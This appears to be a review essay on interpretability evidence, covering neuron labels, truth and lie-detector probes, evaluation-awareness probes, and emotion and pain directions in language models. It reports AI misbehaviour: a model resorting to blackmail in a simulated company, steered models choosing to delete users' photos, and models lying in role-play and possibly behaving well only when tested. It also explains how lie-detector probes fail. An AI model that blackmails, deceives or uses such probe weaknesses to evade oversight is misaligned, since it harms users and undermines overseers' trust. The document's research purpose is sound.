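*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's inputs combine computer security with the Bible, but its output has the same simple function in both cases. The automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John".

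Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs in this way and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs usually kept roughly the same meaning. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented related concepts. A neuron labelled with a fact may therefore help the model recall that fact without being necessary for it.

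Tigges and colleagues tested neuron descriptions in two ways. In the first test, a language model given a neuron's description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a description as vague as "US states" would often be enough to recognise text that activates a neuron for Colorado. In the second, more demanding test, they removed a neuron, then restored it with activations predicted from its description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much of what determines the neuron's activity when it matters to the output. But the restored neuron still writes its original vector, so the test would succeed even if the description omitted what that vector does.

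The choice of text matters here, as it did for BERT's neuron 221. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to the Goodfire studies by pointing out that interpretability was meant to help predict what models do in unexpected situations. Tigges and colleagues partly address this. Using only the descriptions, they could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions apply to at least some inputs outside that corpus.

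In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that adding neurons' output vectors to the activations steers a model about as well as trained methods do. Like other steering results, this is weaker evidence about what the vectors do in ordinary use.

A more specific test supported the labels given to the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the two neurons labelled as tracking whether a sum is odd or even made the model confuse the sum with neighbouring numbers, as expected if the label is right.

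## Claims that a model believes, feels or deceives

Claims about a model's beliefs or feelings usually start from weaker evidence than the removal of Llama's addition neurons provided. The common reasoning has three steps:

1. A direction in the model's activations separates sentences about X from control sentences.
2. The model therefore represents X.
3. The model is therefore in state X.

Researchers can make three increasingly strong claims about a model and a state such as pain, desperation or the belief that a statement is false. The first is that information about the state can be decoded from a direction in the model's activations. The second is that the model represents the state, which on most accounts of representation also requires that the model uses what the direction encodes. The third is that the model is in the state. This adds much more, because a model can represent a state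 without being in it. For example, to continue a story about a grieving widow, a model has to keep track of her grief, whether or not it feels grief itself.

### When vocabulary is enough

Researchers often find such a direction by averaging the activations for sentences about X and subtracting the average for the controls. The same recipe works on static word vectors. If w₁ to wₙ are the vectors of a sentence's words and v is the direction, the sentence's position along v is

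v · (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n = (v · w₁ + … + v · wₙ)/n.

The right-hand side is the average of a fixed score for each word, so the detector is only a weighted word list. It gives "The dog hurt the boy" and "The boy hurt the dog" the same score. It will still separate many sentences about pain from neutral ones if "knife", "funeral" and "humiliated" have high scores and "train" and "sunlight" have low ones.

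Just as a truth probe can end up detecting length instead of truth, it can end up detecting topic, for instance if most of the false statements are about medicine and most of the true ones are about geography.

### Truth probes

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find what a model knows without using any labels for truth. Their method turns each question into two statements, x⁺ (the answer is yes) and x⁻ (the answer is no), and fits a probe p that minimises

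[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe for truth satisfies both terms, because exactly one statement in each pair is true.

But many other probes also have a loss of zero. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it ends with the word "banana", a probe has zero loss if it gives (1, 0) to the pair when the property is present and (0, 1) when it is absent. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved this in 2023. In their experiments, they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, and the method tended to detect which word was added instead of the answer. The method finds whichever contrast is most prominent in the dataset, whether or not that contrast is truth.

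Training a probe on statements labelled true or false doesn't remove the problem. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised badly to negated statements. One would expect this from a probe that detects familiar word pairings, since "Paris is not the capital of France" contains the same pairing as "Paris is the capital of France".

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model to label statements as true or false, then moved its activations along a direction that separated the two kinds. Moving a false statement's activations towards "true" made the model more likely to call it true, and moving a true statement's activations towards "false" had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction when asked to judge a statement. But a lie detector has to work when the model is deciding what to say in a conversation, which is a different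 task.

### Lie detectors and role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on three language models. They told the models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and asked yes-or-no questions that the character would answer incorrectly. As the ordinary assistant, the models answered the same questions truthfully. Each probe was scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random truthful answer above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

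Most of the probes scored well. But every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the test with true and false answers both placed after the role-play prompt.

They also built tests in which the false answer had a property that usually goes with true ones. In one, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

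| What the probe's training data contrast | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Wrong answer follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
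| The researchers' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first four rows almost always rank the wrong answer as more truthful when it follows the rule. They seem to track compliance with instructions more than truth.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on questions whose prompt demands the wrong answer, so that the true answer was not always the compliant one. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. Its role-play score is more informative because the training data contained no such characters. There are probably other confounders, however. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the role-play prompt.

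In the study, an answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if the user asked the model to play a role. This definition is sensible if the aim is to protect users from falsehoods. However, a probe that detects lies by this definition detects departures from the assistant's usual answers, which need not involve an intention to deceive.

A probe that fails such tests doesn't show that the model has lost track of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted only where the prescribed answer is the true one. There, "true" and "prescribed" label the same answers, so a truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer are the same probe. Where the prescribed answer is false, the two labels are opposite, and

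AUC for truth + AUC for the prescribed answer = 1.

A truth score near 0 may therefore mean that the probe tracks the prescribed answer almost perfectly. Truth probes fitted on data from both situations reached an AUC of 1.000 at the final layer, where the original probes scored near zero. The same was true for a model trained with rewards to answer falsely on every deceptive trial tested.

Testing a probe on new topics doesn't necessarily catch such errors. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about history and science from honest answers. All the lies came from one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

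### Does the model believe it is being tested?

Safety evaluations would be misleading if models behaved well only during tests, so researchers have looked for a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, with benchmark questions as the tests and chat requests as ordinary use. She then rewrote chat requests as benchmark-style questions and added conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

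| Probe training | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Chat requests | Chat requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions against chat requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the format. Rewriting the chat requests in a formal, academic style without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe seems to respond to the rigid layout rather than the formal style.

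*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats the second row as evidence of a genuine signal for context, which may be too strong a conclusion. All the chat requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection, and none of the test prompts did, so the second probe could have learned to recognise that collection by its topics.

Even a signal that survives these controls need not be a belief. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate a model's activations into English, and some of the translations describe the model as thinking that someone is testing it. Making a prompt more realistic changes how often these descriptions appear, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this would also happen if the underlying state represented artificiality or benchmark formatting.

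The same paper discusses an experiment in which researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description "even numbers are rewarded", converted the edit into a change in the model's activations, and found that the model's choices changed too. This internal state therefore affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs.

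### Emotion directions and word vectors

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and told it not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for the other emotions' stories.

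The ban removes the word but leaves related vocabulary. In one story about desperation, a man has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest, and words for such events often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text. Barenholtz tested how much this vocabulary could explain, using static word vectors as he did for places and dates. The original stories were not public, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same prompt.

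Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors on topics he had left out when finding the directions. They separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, and identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Directions made only from the vectors for the emotions' names, without any stories, reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. Decoding emotions from stories that never name them is therefore poor evidence that a model represents more than associations between words. Barenholtz did not include Claude's activations for these stories in the comparison, so it doesn't show how much better Claude would have done.

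Some of the evidence from Claude is harder to reproduce with word vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues also used graded scenarios, in which one quantity changes and the wording stays nearly the same. For example, a user might report taking 500 or 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller. The averaged word vectors of the two messages are almost identical, so if activation along a fear direction rises with the dose, it must reflect something about what the number means in context.

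### A pain direction in 25 models

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) looked for pain in 25 open models. Its main dataset has 200 sentences that end with "I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, as in "The knife slices into my finger." The controls include fear ("The footsteps behind me get closer"), anger, painless sensations and neutral events. Barenholtz repeated the decoding with static vectors, and Tagliabue and colleagues responded with further comparisons, shown in the last two rows.

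| Measure | Static word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for pain, natural sentences | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| AUC for pain, sentences from a rigid template | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity of the two resulting directions | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Harm to the model minus the user's suffering | −0.44 to +0.30 | +1.03 |

Word associations account for much of the decoding. They also reproduce part of the evidence that the direction is specific to pain. The pain direction's cosine similarity to the fear direction was only 0.12, but the researchers had subtracted controls that included sentences about fear. When they used neutral sentences as the controls for both directions, the similarity rose to 0.58. Barenholtz found the same change in static vectors.

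The last row of the table comes from 420 short conversations and is the strongest evidence that vocabulary alone does not explain the results. The pain direction was more active when a user insulted, rejected or manipulated the model than when the user described their own suffering. The difference averaged 1.03 standard deviations and had the same sign in all 25 models. The fear and negative-emotion directions were more active when the user described their own suffering.

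Changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot" lowered the average score for insults from 0.58 to 0.12, although the words are nearly the same. But part of the effect comes from addressing the model at all. Neutral conversations averaged −0.35, praise, compassion and validation averaged −0.03, and harm to the model averaged 0.43, so kind messages produced about two fifths of the rise that hostile ones did.

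It is also unclear whether the direction concerns the model's own pain. The result hardly changed when the researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant insulted the user, and read the activations just before the user's reply. It also hardly changed when they told the model it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. Conversations about a user's physical pain, such as a broken arm, scored lowest of all 21 kinds, below casual chat. In conversations, the direction may mostly track hostility towards whoever speaks next. Tagliabue and colleagues think their results are compatible with this reading but do not settle whether it is correct.

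### Steering towards desperation and pain

Static word vectors have no behaviour, so they cannot account for an intervention's effect on what a model does. In a simulated company, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards desperation and away from calm raised this rate to 72%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 0%.

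Tagliabue and colleagues first added the pain direction while models continued neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As they increased the direction's strength, all 25 models wrote about vague discomfort, then about worthlessness and failure, and finally produced repetition or nonsense. This is weak evidence of a pain-like state, because passing the direction through the output weights also raises the scores of words such as "hurt", "shame" and "worthless".

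The behavioural test is more informative. A fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B had to choose between two buttons with written descriptions. The table shows how often it chose the first option when steered with vectors of equal length.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
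| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

General disruption of the model is unlikely to explain the effect. The steered model answered factual questions as accurately as before, and in each of four comparisons, at most 5 of 100 additional random directions had as large an effect.

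But steering may make the model name whichever option mentions serious harm, so its choices may not express a preference for harm. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model gave the harmful one as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. The effect also depends on a narrow range of doses. At half the dose, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the dose, they depended on which button came first.

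Animals in pain often work for relief, but the steered model did not. When offered free pain relief or a switch connected to nothing, it chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering and 81% with a random direction. In another experiment, OLMo-2 32B could use a tool to remove the steering. It used the tool on 2% to 5% of turns under the pain direction and 7% to 9% under random ones. In earlier runs, which are not directly comparable, it removed a different, negative-valence direction on 21% to 35% of turns, which suggests that this kind of test can detect relief-seeking.

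### Harding's criteria applied to the pain direction

These results can be sorted with three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if:

- the activations carry information about the property;
- the system uses this information to perform its task;
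- an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The third criterion is meant to explain failures. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If it represents parts of speech, it may have made the error because it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models* rejects this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Geiger and colleagues apply the criterion to their small equality network, where treating two different inputs as the same helps explain a wrong output.

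The pain direction meets the information criterion for pain described in a sentence. It is less clear whether the direction carries information about harm to the model in particular, given the results of swapping the roles.

There is little evidence so far that the direction meets the second criterion. Steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that they rely on it in ordinary use. In 140 conversations where users mistreated the model, the direction was active without any steering, yet the model never chose the harmful button in 560 choices. Tagliabue and colleagues also removed the direction from the weights that write to the residual stream, and 24 of 25 models still replied to hostile users in essentially the same way. The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which sometimes began to treat hostility as a joke. The null result is fairly weak evidence that the models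 don't use the direction, because they showed little distress that the removal could have reduced.

Nobody seems to have tested whether this direction can misrepresent. Steered models continue a neutral sentence with complaints of suffocating in a drawer, but that task has no correct answer, so it can't reveal an error. A better task would be to judge whether the speaker in a passage is in pain. Researchers could look for passages that the model misjudges, check whether the activation along the direction is on the wrong side, and see whether moving it to the other side corrects the answer without affecting other judgements.

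Harding limits the criteria to representations by a system's components. Meeting all three criteria would justify the second step of the common reasoning, but the third step would still need a separate argument.

### Dismissing a state that the model uses

Finding similar emotion directions in word vectors also doesn't show that a model's emotion directions are only statistics. The circle of months follows from word counts too, yet Llama uses it to identify the month in a question. A desperation direction could likewise begin as a summary of which words occur together and later influence whether a model blackmails someone. Barenholtz makes this distinction himself and excludes steering and behaviour from his comparison.

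Ignoring the blackmail result because of the word vectors would mean losing a possible warning sign of blackmail and a way to reduce it. To test whether desperation also causes Claude to blackmail without steering, researchers could remove the desperation direction only in trials where it is naturally active, and compare the effect with that of removing another equally prominent direction.

Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude's emotion representations influence its output, but deny that this makes them functional emotions. They argue that fear narrows people's attention, speeds up their decisions and changes their motivation, whereas Claude's representations affect its output like any other feature of the context. They also argue that a consistent direction for each emotion looks more like a learned concept than an emotion, because brain activity for the same emotion varies between people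 and occasions.

Their standard is reasonable, but the evidence they discuss doesn't show that Claude fails it. The sequence of operations in a transformer is fixed, as they point out, but how much each position attends to the others depends on the activations. A fear direction could therefore narrow attention to threatening parts of a prompt. Researchers could check this by steering the model along that direction and measuring which parts of the prompt its attention heads attend to.

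### Function and experience

Sofroniew and colleagues claim that Claude has functional emotions, meaning patterns of perception and behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion, but not that it feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats their results as evidence about emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. It notes that Claude has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker, and that those for the present speaker overlap with directions taken from stories about third parties. Some of what looks like the model's own emotion may therefore come from the same computations it uses for characters.

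Tagliabue and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that steering makes the model play a character in pain. Even a functional claim should therefore specify whose state the activations represent and which of the emotion's effects researchers have observed. For the pain direction, the observed effects include harmful choices but not attempts to get relief.

None of these experiments measures experience. Inferring feelings from a model's functions requires a theory of which functions are enough for consciousness, and philosophers disagree about that. They also disagree about whether pain has to be conscious to matter morally. If word vectors reproduce a decoding result, that result is weak evidence that the model has a feeling, but this doesn't show that the model has none.

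The models' own statements are no more reliable. Before fine-tuning, all eight of Qwen 2.5 32B's replies to questions about its state contained a denial that it has feelings. After fine-tuning on 1,684 examples chosen to remove such denials, none of its eight replies did. The replies depended on what developers had trained the model to produce, so neither the denials nor their absence is good evidence about experience.
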